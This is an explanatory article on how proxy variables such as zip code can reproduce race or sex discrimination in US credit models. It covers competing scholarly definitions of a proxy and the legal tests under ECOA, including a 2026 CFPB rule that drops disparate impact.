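# Proxy variables for race, sex and other protected classes in credit models, and how they are identified

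## Credit models, protected classes and the problem of stand-in variables

In consumer lending, a proxy variable is data that stands in for a characteristic lenders may not use, such as an applicant's race or sex. A lender can leave race and sex out of its model and still refuse or overcharge one group more often than another, because a zip code, job history or spending record carries some of the same information. US federal law has prohibited discrimination in home lending since 1968 and in credit generally since 1974. Regulators, statisticians and lenders have since developed tests for finding proxy variables.

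### How lenders build a credit model

A credit model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely they are to default, which usually means falling seriously behind on a loan. Its builder starts with past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. For each borrower, the data contain a set of variables, as they stood at an early date, and a label showing whether the borrower later defaulted. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab drew up with large banks, lists the usual variables from credit-bureau files: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts and recent applications for new credit.

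The three national credit bureaus used about 15 million anonymous credit files to build VantageScore, one of the two best-known general credit scores in the United States, according to a 2007 account by the Federal Reserve. They took the variables from June 2003 records, then looked at how the same people's accounts had performed.

*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that lending models use a measurable substitute for creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. Someone has to decide what counts as a default and over what period, for example a missed payment within two years. That choice of label can put a group at a disadvantage before any question about proxies arises. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer who defines a good worker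 as one who is rarely late, and so marks down people who can only afford to live far from the office. Credit data also lack labels for applicants the lender refused, because they never had the chance to repay.

With the data in hand, the builder fits a formula to them. The traditional choice is logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight. If p is the probability of default and x₁ to xₖ are the applicant's variables, the model is

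log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

and the fitting procedure picks the weights b that make the defaults in the past data most probable. Lenders often convert the weights into a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Such a table might award 40 points for no late payments in the past two years, 15 for one and none for more, and so on through the other variables.

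The lender then turns the score into a decision. In FinRegLab's illustration, a lender approves everyone who scores 700 or more, rejects everyone below 600 and reviews those in between more closely. The lender can also use the score to set the interest rate. A borrower at 760 might get a mortgage at 6% and a borrower at 660 the same mortgage at 6.7%. So a variable that lowers one group's scores can push some of its members below the cutoff and make credit more expensive for the rest.

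### What machine learning changes

Logistic regression assumes, often wrongly, that a variable changes the risk in the same direction and by a consistent amount, whatever else is in the file. A recent missed payment on a card that somebody hardly uses is a weaker warning than one on a card in daily use. People who use a moderate share of their available credit may be safer than both those who use almost none of it and those who use nearly all. A model builder can work around such cases by hand, for instance by fitting separate scorecards to different kinds of applicant, but this takes time. According to FinRegLab, most models of that sort have fewer than a dozen segments.

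Machine-learning methods search for these patterns automatically. A common type, best known from XGBoost, builds many decision trees. Each tree splits the borrowers on one variable, splits the resulting groups on another, and continues until it reaches small groups with similar risk. The model then combines the predictions of all the trees. The splits can detect interactions, where one variable matters only in the presence of another, without anyone specifying them in advance.

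The extra flexibility often improves accuracy, though a lender may be able to get most of the benefit with a much simpler model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) compared XGBoost with more transparent models on loans from the online lender Lending Club. The transparent models performed comparably while using only 10 variables, 88.5% fewer.

A logistic regression has one weight per variable, which a reviewer looking for proxies can read directly. In a tree-based model, the same variable may raise the risk in one branch and lower it in another. Builders of logistic regressions also try to avoid strongly correlated variables, because the correlation makes the weights less reliable. Builders of tree-based models worry about this less and can include many overlapping variables, which makes it easier for several harmless-looking variables to reveal race or sex in combination.

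### Measuring how well a model ranks people

The usual summary of a model's accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every defaulter as riskier than every repayer has an AUC of 1.

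Suppose a model assigned risks of 30% and 10% to two borrowers who defaulted, and 20%, 8% and 5% to three who repaid. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly and gets one wrong, because it assigned that defaulter a risk of 10% and the repayer 20%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Doubling every predicted risk in the example would leave it unchanged, so a high AUC does not mean that a predicted risk of 10% is accurate or that the lender's cutoff is sensible. The AUC also works for any outcome with two values. To look for proxies, a tester can replace "defaulted" with "is a woman" and measure how well a lender's variables rank women above men.

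### Protected classes

Two federal statutes contain the main prohibitions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to every kind of credit. Congress passed it in 1974, after hearings where witnesses described practices such as lenders requiring single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the act at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added the other classes in 1976. The Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes the rules under the act, which are called Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers loans for buying, building or repairing a home and loans secured by one. The United States Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023) lists the classes that this second act protects, with the dates of the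 amendments.

| Protected class | ECOA, all credit | Fair Housing Act, home loans |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin | 1976 | 1968 |
| Sex | 1974 | 1974 |
| Marital status | 1974 | – |
| Age, for anyone old enough to sign a contract | 1976 | – |
| Income from public assistance | 1976 | – |
| Good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law | 1976 | – |
| Disability ("handicap" in the statute) | – | 1988 |
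| Familial status | – | 1988 |

Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it if age does not count against applicants who are 62 or over.

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected class, openly or through a stand-in, with or without hostility towards the group. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected class without sufficient justification. A lender can justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet. Regulators applied both ideas under the ECOA for decades, until the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026.

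### Why deleting race does not remove its influence

The standard example of a proxy is the neighbourhood. In redlining, lenders marked out districts where they would not lend because people of color lived there. These lenders could use an applicant's address instead of asking about race.

Old-style redlining was deliberate, but a model can produce much the same result without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a town has two districts, Northside and Southside, and 1,000 past borrowers, half of them Black and half white. Northside has 450 Black borrowers and 50 white borrowers, and Southside has the reverse. Suppose that 12% of the Black borrowers and 6% of the white borrowers defaulted, for reasons missing from the lender's files (perhaps smaller family savings), and that within each race the default rate was the same in both districts.

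A model with access to race and district would put all its weight on race and none on district, because district adds no information once race is known. If the lender removes race, district becomes a useful predictor. Northside had 57 defaults (54 among Black borrowers and 3 among white borrowers), a rate of 11.4%, while Southside had 33 (6 and 27), a rate of 6.6%. The fitting procedure therefore gives district the weight that race used to have.

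If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and next year's applicants resemble last year's borrowers, the model that includes race would refuse every Black applicant and no white applicants. The model without race would refuse everyone in Northside, where 90% of the Black applicants and 10% of the white applicants live. Removing race therefore lowers the refusal rate for Black applicants from 100% to 90%. It also causes the lender to refuse white Northside residents, whose risk in this example is no higher than that of white people across town.

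Another explanation fits the lender's files equally well. Suppose that race made no difference to repayment but living in Northside did, because a large local employer had closed. Borrowers of both races defaulted at 11.4% in Northside and 6.6% in Southside. The files would again contain 57 defaults in Northside and 33 in Southside, so the model would be the same and the lender would refuse the same people. In this case, however, the district itself would be relevant to repayment. The only way to distinguish the two explanations using the lending data is to compare Black and white borrowers within each district, which requires knowing each borrower's race.

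### Why most lenders do not know their applicants' race

Outside the mortgage market, US lenders generally do not know an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of Regulation B, bars creditors from asking about these characteristics, with a few exceptions. An application form may offer a choice of titles such as Ms. or Mr. only if it makes clear that the choice is optional. For individual unsecured credit, such as most credit cards, the lender also may not ask about marital status, except where state law treats a couple's property as jointly owned.

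Mortgages are the large exception. Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in 1975 in response to redlining, and mortgage lenders covered by it must collect and report applicants' race and sex. A company that makes both home loans and car loans may therefore have a record of race for its mortgage applicants but not for its car loan applicants. Small-business credit is due to get its own reporting requirements, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028 under the rule described in the National Law Review's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed-Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026).

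Regulation B lets any lender ask applicants about race and sex to test its own compliance, provided it tells them why it is asking and that they need not answer. Lenders very rarely ask. Kumar and colleagues report one suggested explanation, that lenders fear the data would support claims of bias against them, and add that a lender might also expect the data to help plaintiffs in court.

The ban on collecting data about applicants' race outside mortgage lending has long been disputed. It was meant to make discrimination harder by keeping loan officers from knowing an applicant's race. Critics reply that it also hides discrimination from everyone else, and they cite the mortgage data as evidence that collection helps regulators and may restrain lenders. Banks have objected that the mortgage data are costly to gather and lead to false accusations. In 2003 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote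 Regulation B, considered lifting the ban and decided against it. It cited the risk of misuse and said that lenders who collected the data voluntarily would probably use inconsistent standards, making it impossible to compare them. Testers outside the mortgage market therefore mostly estimate race from names and addresses.

### Three questions about a suspect variable

The example of the two districts contains three separate questions, and it is easy to run them together.

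1. Does the variable reveal the protected class? District plainly does in the example, since a guess at race based on it would be right nine times out of ten.
2. Does it predict default only because it reveals the class? In the story about family savings it does, and in the story about the closed employer it does not.
3. Does the model actually use the variable in that way? A variable may reveal race and have no other predictive value, and still do little harm in a particular model that gives it almost no weight. In a model built from trees it may matter for some applicants and be irrelevant for others.

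Lenders' own reviews deal with these questions unevenly. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders check their models. One vendor said that most firms start by reading through the list of variables and asking whether each has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. Reviewers may then look for variables that are highly correlated with a protected class. The correlation helps show whether a variable reveals the class, but not why the variable predicts default. The correlation between race and district is the same in both stories about Northside, and a reviewer's intuition could easily favour either one.

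## What it means to call a variable a proxy

People who agree on every fact about Northside can still disagree about whether district is a proxy for race there. Some would call it a proxy because it reveals race. Others would first ask why district predicts default, or whether the lender meant to exclude anyone. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared definitions from law and computer science and concluded that none is clearly the right one. Everyday usage also varies, since "zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a statistical link, while "the credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does.

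### The elements of a proxy

Tschantz breaks the definitions down into relationships among the suspect variable, the protected class and the model's score. Five of these relationships matter most for credit.

- Capacity is how accurately the variable can recreate the class. In the Northside example, a guess at race from district is right nine times out of ten.
- Use means that the variable affects the score.
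- Impact means that the scores, or the decisions based on them, end up linked to the class, whichever variable is responsible.
- Capacity-induced use means that the model uses the variable because it tracks the class.
- Substitution means that the model uses the variable because it cannot use the class itself.

Tschantz also asks whether the model leaves out the class itself, as US credit models normally do, and whether using the variable produces the impact. Tschantz would not call a variable a proxy unless it had some capacity, and the term "proxy discrimination" generally requires use as well. Each further element strengthens the case for calling the variable a proxy.

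Capacity-induced use and substitution usually occur together. If family savings explain the defaults in Northside, for example, the model uses district because district tracks race, and it does so only because the lender removed race. But Tschantz gives two examples, easily adapted to lending, in which one occurs without the other.

Suppose a lender could reach the accuracy it needs with either race or a set of bank records that are unrelated to race but cost money. The lender would use race if it were allowed to, but it isn't, so it buys the records. This is substitution without capacity, because the records are in the model as a result of the ban on race but reveal nothing about anyone's race.

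Suppose that zip code predicts default only because it correlates with race, and that the lender fits its model by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so tends to spread weight across all the variables that help predict default. The model would use zip code even if race were also included, so it uses zip code because of the correlation with race, not because of the ban on using race.

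Substitution is a poor definition by itself, because it would include the bank records, which hardly anyone would call a proxy for race. Statisticians nevertheless often start from it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats proxy discrimination as a case of omitted-variable bias, the distortion that arises when a formula lacks a relevant factor and a correlated variable takes over some of its weight. This version is safer because it requires the variable to correlate with the missing factor.

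### How the main definitions combine the elements

Law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected class and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are gene variants linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model already included each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably add nothing, so membership is a proxy for genetics. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict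 claims just as well among applicants of the same race.

Because Prince and Schwarcz's definition includes the words "at least in part", a variable whose predictive power comes partly from race and partly from elsewhere would qualify as a proxy. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads the definition more strictly, as requiring that all of a variable's predictive power come from its link with the class. On that reading, zip code would not be a proxy for race, since it also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment after a model controlled for race. Prince and Schwarcz's Facebook example lends some support to Hellman's reading, because membership in that example has no predictive power once genetics is controlled for.

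Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A proxy is any variable downstream of the protected class "that we choose to label as a proxy". Their test is whether changing the proxy would change the prediction. If R is the prediction and P the proxy, a model is free of proxy discrimination when

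P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

where "do(P = p)" means setting the proxy to p by intervention and letting the effects follow. For Northside, this amounts to imagining that the lender's applicants all moved there and asking whether their predicted risks would change.

Deleting the variable does not always satisfy this condition. Suppose moving to Northside reduces a person's savings by $2,000, and a model that omits district subtracts one percentage point of risk for every $1,000 saved. The move still raises predicted risk by two points because it lowers savings. To cancel that effect, the model would have to include district and subtract two points for Northside residents.

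Kilbertus and colleagues' definition misses variables that reveal a trait without being one of its effects. Tschantz mentions an employer that tries to avoid people with high medical costs by looking for those willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other, so the willingness would not be a proxy for low costs under this definition. The definition departs further from the others by leaving people free to choose which variables to label as proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for "resolving" variables, which the protected class influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. The causal graph doesn't determine whether a variable such as income is a proxy or a resolving variable.

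In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues set two conditions for proxy use. The model must use the variable, and the variable and the protected class must each predict the other, which is stricter than requiring only that the variable predict the class. In their example, a bank lends to applicants from one mostly white zip code and one mostly Black one, and refuses applicants from another mostly white zip code and another mostly Black one. The bank could work out most applicants' race from their zip codes, but its rule does not separate applicants by race, so there is no proxy use. Their method searches inside a model for calculations that do separate applicants this way, but people must judge which proxy uses are wrong.

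Hellman describes two other kinds of definition that depend less on statistics. Under the first, a variable is a proxy for race if it correlates with race because of past discrimination or injustice. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds a similar view, but she doesn't require the variable to correlate with race today, as long as acts of discrimination explain why it picks out the people it does. These accounts fit zip codes well but fit the Facebook group badly, since people with a genetic risk would seek each other out even in a perfectly just society. Under the second kind of definition, a variable is a proxy only if somebody uses it to select members of the class.

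### Simple and complex proxies

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adopts Tschantz's distinction between capacity and use. It also distinguishes simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex proxies, which are sets of variables that jointly reveal the protected class.

Their example is a school that once admitted only boys and later admitted girls too. Once enough women have graduated, attendance is only a weak sign of sex, and so is age. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. A decision-tree model could find this combination by splitting on school and then on age. In a similar example from Tschantz, the language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant once the country is known. One could call language a proxy given the country, or call the pair a joint proxy.

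Clearing variables one at a time is risky because variables can jointly predict race. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding by the legal scholar Talia Gillis that the variables in US mortgage data collectively predict race better than zip code does. A lender that removed only zip code could therefore still have most of the information needed to reconstruct race, whether or not its model did so.

### Zip codes and credit scores under each definition

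The two stories about Northside can test the definitions if each district is a single zip code. A second invented example covers the ordinary credit score. Half of a lender's applicants are Black and half are white. 60% of the Black applicants and 40% of the white applicants score below 660. Regardless of race, 15% of applicants who score below 660 would default, compared with 5% of those who score 660 or higher. The lender refuses everyone below 660.

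| Definition | Zip code, if family savings explain the defaults | Zip code, if the closed employer explains them | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity-induced use (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | No | No |
| Substitution | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of race that people label a proxy (Kilbertus and colleagues) | If so labelled | If so labelled | If so labelled |
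| Two-way association plus use (Datta and colleagues) | To a high degree | To a high degree | To a low degree |
| Link due to past injustice | If injustice segregated the town | If injustice segregated the town | If injustice lowered the scores |
| Intention | If the lender chose it to reach race | If the lender chose it to reach race | If the lender chose it to reach race |

Only capacity-induced use and substitution distinguish the two stories about zip code, so anyone who thinks the lender does something worse in the savings story than in the employer story needs one of them, or something similar. Some of the predictive power of real zip codes would probably disappear if the model controlled for race, and some would remain, so whether they count as proxies depends on the choice between "in part" and "entirely".

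The credit score in the example has an impact, since the lender refuses 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants. It also has some capacity, since a guess at race based on the cutoff would be right 60% of the time. But it predicts default equally well within each race, and adding race to the model would not change its weight. The Federal Reserve relied on a definition of this kind when it concluded in 2007 that credit characteristics do not act as proxies for race. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, objects that such a definition depends on what the model predicts, so the same variable could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of another outcome. This is hardly a defect for Prince and Schwarcz, who want to know why a variable is useful for a given purpose. It is more of a problem for a lender that wants one list of forbidden variables for all its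 models.

The conclusion about credit scores can reverse if the definition of a proxy takes history into account. Suppose the low scores in the example reflect smaller family savings, and the savings are smaller because earlier lenders refused to finance homes in Black neighbourhoods. The score would then be a proxy under the definition based on past injustice, even though it measures default risk correctly. Someone who accepts that definition could still allow lenders to use the score, but would have to explain why this proxy is tolerable and others are not.

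Some scholars doubt that better statistics could resolve these disagreements. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that courts have long used features such as ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide a person's race. If such features partly constitute race, a model cannot neatly hold race fixed while varying its "proxies". The article concludes that choosing a definition is a political decision, which programmers now often make by intuition. Hellman reaches the related conclusion that calling a neutral trait a proxy for race means saying that people should treat its use as they would treat the use of race. If Hellman is right, correlation alone cannot justify a definition, which also needs an account of why using race is wrong.

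### Is every correlate of race a proxy?

A simple argument leads from the broadest definition to a sweeping ban.

1. A lender may not use race to decide who gets credit.
2. Using a proxy for race is a way of using race.
3. Every variable that correlates with race is a proxy for race.
4. So a lender may not use any variable that correlates with race.

Premise 2 has wide support, because a ban on using race would mean little if lenders could do the same thing indirectly. Premise 3 matches how people often talk. Tschantz quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil, who says zip code is "of course" a proxy for race in a segregated society.

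Income, debts, length of credit history and credit scores all tend to correlate with race, at least weakly, so a ban on every variable that correlates with a protected class would cover them all. Finding better variables would not solve the problem. Weerts and colleagues point out that if the outcome itself is associated with the class, any sufficiently accurate prediction of it will be too. Where default rates differ between groups, such a ban would therefore rule out accurate prediction. Tschantz thinks that banning everything that meets some loose definition of a proxy would disallow almost all classification, and Datta and colleagues warn that prohibiting every set of variables that predicts a protected class would exclude most machine-learned models. O'Neil acknowledges that "there are so many proxies to race". In credit, according to Kumar and colleagues, the history of the ECOA and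 its enforcement generally supports the use of variables with some statistical relation to a protected class.

Most critics reject premise 3. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which correlates with race. A doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race, however strong the correlation. Prince and Schwarcz would agree, since the test's usefulness does not come from its correlation with race.

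A defender of the argument can reply that capacity is a matter of degree, and that only the strongest proxies must be removed. Two recent proposals take this approach. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that when two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses zip code, lenders should prefer the other. Lenders would aim to minimize total proxy power, and lawmakers could gradually develop caps for cases where the models are not equally accurate. Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, suggests a threshold for each variable, using the capacity of accepted variables such as credit scores as a reference point.

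The reply avoids the absurd conclusion but weakens the argument. If a weak proxy is only a weak way of using race, premise 2 no longer leads directly to a ban, and someone has to decide how strong a proxy can be before it is unacceptable. Sharma's reference point cannot settle that for a critic who thinks credit scores themselves are unacceptable. A proxy's strength also depends on where it is measured. Tschantz imagines a variable that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta, and asks whether it is a proxy in a hiring model that employers use mostly in Atlanta. A cap on each variable would also miss complex proxies, which is a reason to prefer Fagan's total. No cap on capacity can distinguish the two stories about Northside, because the capacity is the same in both.

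### Intended and unintended proxies

Redlining is the standard case of an intended proxy. An intended proxy does not have to help predict default, because the person who chooses it wants to exclude a group. A standard fitting procedure would tend to ignore a variable with no predictive value, so somebody would have to force such a proxy into the model.

The fitting procedure gives weight to an unintended proxy because doing so improves accuracy, and the lender may never learn why it does. Prince and Schwarcz discuss car and home insurers that use credit information to predict claims. Critics call credit information a proxy for race or income. It might be a proxy for income if poorer customers more often claim for losses only slightly above their deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Insurers tend to believe that credit information reflects how careful people are, and Prince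 and Schwarcz think much of the available evidence supports them, but an insurer could sincerely believe this and be wrong.

Prince and Schwarcz consider unintended proxies virtually inevitable in machine learning when the protected trait contains predictive information that no permitted variable in the data captures more directly. If the obvious proxies are removed, the model then relies on less obvious ones. Better data can reduce this reliance. For example, sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more safely than young men, so a model that is not given sex might infer it from other facts. Records of sudden braking make that inference less useful because they measure driving more directly. In the family savings example, data on savings would similarly make district redundant.

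A lender can also intend a variable to serve as a proxy when it cannot do so. Tschantz notes that a person can act on a false stereotype and pick a variable that has no real correlation with the class. That variable would pass a statistical test even though the lender intended to discriminate.

Intent plays a large role in US law, and a lender's knowledge can make it unclear whether discrimination is intentional. Prince and Schwarcz assume that a model's discrimination is unintentional unless someone designs the model to discriminate, or at least keeps using it knowing that it does. A lender that tests its model, finds an unintended proxy and leaves it in place might therefore be in a worse position than one that never looked. Tschantz quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich, who warn that a rule based only on what employers knew about their models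 would discourage them from examining the models closely.

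## What the law treats as a proxy

Neither of the main US fair-lending statutes defines a proxy. Someone who objects to a variable in a lender's model has to claim either disparate treatment, in which the lender uses the variable to disguise discrimination against a protected class, or disparate impact, which does not depend on the lender's intent. Since 21 July 2026, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have recognized only disparate treatment. Two lawsuits challenge that change, and disparate-impact claims are still possible under other laws.

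### Proxies as disguised disparate treatment

Some variables are such obvious substitutes for a protected class that a court can infer an intent to discriminate from their use. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews. Almost everyone who wears a yarmulke is Jewish, and it is hard to think of another reason for the tax.

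A strong correlation with a protected class does not prove intentional discrimination if the decision-maker had some other reason for the policy. Massachusetts used to prefer veterans for government jobs, at a time when at least 98% of those veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference because it accepted that the state wanted to help veterans. The Court held that intentional discrimination means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect is not enough. Neither case concerned credit, but the same distinction applies to a lender that knows one of its variables tracks race.

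Fagan thinks knowledge of a variable's link to a protected class should matter more when the link is very strong. Suppose an accent reveals a person's national origin 95% of the time, and a university routinely rejects applicants who have that accent. The university can hardly claim not to have noticed the link. If it could also have learned everything it legitimately wanted to know from other variables, the accent has almost no use except to screen by national origin. Fagan suggests courts may come to treat the knowing use of such a superfluous variable as disparate treatment.

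A variable is not unlawful merely because it can reveal a protected class. The official commentary to Regulation B allows lenders to ask for credit information that may indirectly disclose an applicant's marital status.

### The three steps of an impact case

Disparate impact began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an electricity company required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements less often, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited the requirements regardless of the company's motives. In 1977 the Federal Reserve adopted the idea in Regulation B as the "effects test".

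Until 2026 the commentary illustrated the test with a bank that requires a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. Such a rule could lead the bank to reject women and minority applicants more often than others. In a hypothetical case against the rule, the bank requires an income of $40,000 for a $1,000 overdraft, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. 800 of the men and 600 of the women earn enough.

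The challenger first identifies the rule and shows that it excludes a protected class at a substantially higher rate. Here 60% of the women and 80% of the men qualify, so the women's rate is three quarters of the men's. A rule of thumb from employment law treats any ratio below four fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. Fagan notes that lawyers now widely regard this cutoff as arbitrary and typically use other statistical measures. With 2,000 applicants, chance would almost never produce a gap this large.

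The bank then has to show that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as avoiding defaults. The test in the commentary was whether there was a "demonstrable relationship" between the income requirement and creditworthiness at the level of credit involved. Suppose the bank offered the same overdraft before it had a minimum income, and 12% of customers who earned less than $40,000 defaulted, compared with 5% of those who earned more. That difference would probably be enough to justify the minimum. The bank would find the same minimum harder to defend for a $100 overdraft if nearly all customers repaid it.

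The challenger can still win by finding a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the bank used the income people have left after rent and debt payments, with a cutoff that again admits 1,400 applicants, 740 men and 660 women. If 5% of them would default, as under the old rule, the bank has no good reason to keep its minimum. If 7% would default, it can argue that the alternative does not serve its need as well. The cost of switching matters too. Fagan imagines a lender that defends a model relying heavily on zip code on the ground that it is cheaper than buying credit reports, and thinks the outcome would depend on how broadly a court defines business need.

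Nobody in this case has to decide whether income is a proxy for sex, and nobody in the Northside example has to decide whether district is a proxy for race. The lender can point out that Northside residents defaulted more often, whether the reason was family savings or a closed employer. The outcome would then depend on whether there is a better alternative to using district. If savings explain the defaults, data on savings would probably predict default better than district does and harm fewer Black applicants. If the closure hurt everyone in Northside, there may be no better alternative.

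Finding an alternative is much harder when the rule is a model with hundreds of variables. According to federal regulators' 2009 examination procedures, that burden has nevertheless fallen on the challenger. Some scholars want to require lenders to make a reasonable search for alternatives. Fagan objects that courts would have to examine the lender's model and data in detail to decide whether the lender had stopped searching too soon. Fagan would prefer a competition in which each side builds a model and a court tests both on data that neither side has seen. This would work only if challengers could get enough data to build a competitive model.

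### What the 2026 rule changed

The CFPB published its amendments to Regulation B on 22 April 2026. The old regulation stated that Congress had intended an effects test for decisions about creditworthiness, whereas the new one states that the act does not provide for such a test. The CFPB also replaced the commentary on impact cases, including the income example, with a new comment 6(a)-2.

Under the new comment, the ECOA prohibits neutral practices only when a criterion functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of that characteristic. This is closest to the intention-based definition of a proxy among those scholars have proposed.

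The overdraft minimum is therefore lawful under the amended rules unless the bank adopted it to keep women out. A car-loan model that rejects everyone in Northside is also lawful, provided that the lender did not choose district as a stand-in for race. Model fitting involves no intent, so a proxy it produces will rarely meet the exception unless someone at the lender wanted that result.

The wording leaves several cases open.

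- A lender might buy an ordinary score from a vendor and use it in order to exclude a group. The word "applied" seems to cover this, although the vendor designed the score innocently.
- A lender might believe a false stereotype and pick a variable that has no real correlation with race. It is unclear whether such a variable "functions" as a proxy. The comment also contains a general ban on discriminating on a prohibited basis, which might apply instead.
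- A lender might test its model, learn that a variable stands in for race, and keep it because it improves accuracy. By the reasoning in *Feeney*, knowing this is not the same as intending it. By Fagan's, the answer would depend on whether other variables could do the same job.
- A lender might choose its variables in order to approve more women. Because the comment mentions "advantaging", that could count as intentional discrimination too, which is a risk for lenders that adjust their models to narrow a gap.

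Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep testing their decisions with estimates of applicants' race and sex. They pointed out that other federal and state laws would still require lenders to consider the effects of their policies. The CFPB declined to add anything to the rule, saying that guidance on compliance with the ECOA would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to tell lenders how to comply with other laws. Industry commenters also wanted a statement that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the CFPB left that question to the courts. Lenders may therefore keep testing, but they have no assurance about how a regulator or court would use the results.

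### The argument over the statute's wording

The ECOA bars lenders from discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected classes. The CFPB argues that these words cover a lender's reasons but not the effects of its decisions. It contrasts them with two statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims. One says employers may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the other, the Fair Housing Act, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), most of the justices agreed that a ban on age discrimination that, like the ECOA, had no such phrase did not cover disparate impact.

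In 1977 the Federal Reserve relied entirely on legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB does not dispute that the report supports impact claims, but it argues that a committee report cannot authorize them if the statute does not.

Opponents of the rule have a strong reply from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The act's separate section on home loans makes it unlawful to discriminate "because of" race and other characteristics. That section's wording is very similar to the ECOA's and contains no phrase about effects, but the Court held that it covers disparate impact.

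The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on features that the ECOA lacks. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected classes, which would be unnecessary if the act prohibited only disparate treatment. The Court also cited a 1979 case about a school-funding statute that placed a phrase about discrimination right beside one about disproportionate results. By contrast, the ECOA's exceptions, such as the one for scoring systems that use age, permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment. These differences are real, but they mean that two nearly identical prohibitions have different meanings because of the sentences around them.

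Lower courts have mostly favored the opponents but have said little about the act's text. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the ECOA allows impact claims, one in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two more have assumed so without deciding. Opponents also cite the act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They infer that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as acting on purpose and recklessly.

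The CFPB also fears that lenders will balance their decisions by race to avoid disparate-impact claims, which it thinks would raise constitutional problems. Opponents reply that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that credit differs from college admissions because approving one applicant does not require refusing another. They add that disparate-impact claims are especially important for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB responds that any gap in the law was Congress's choice.

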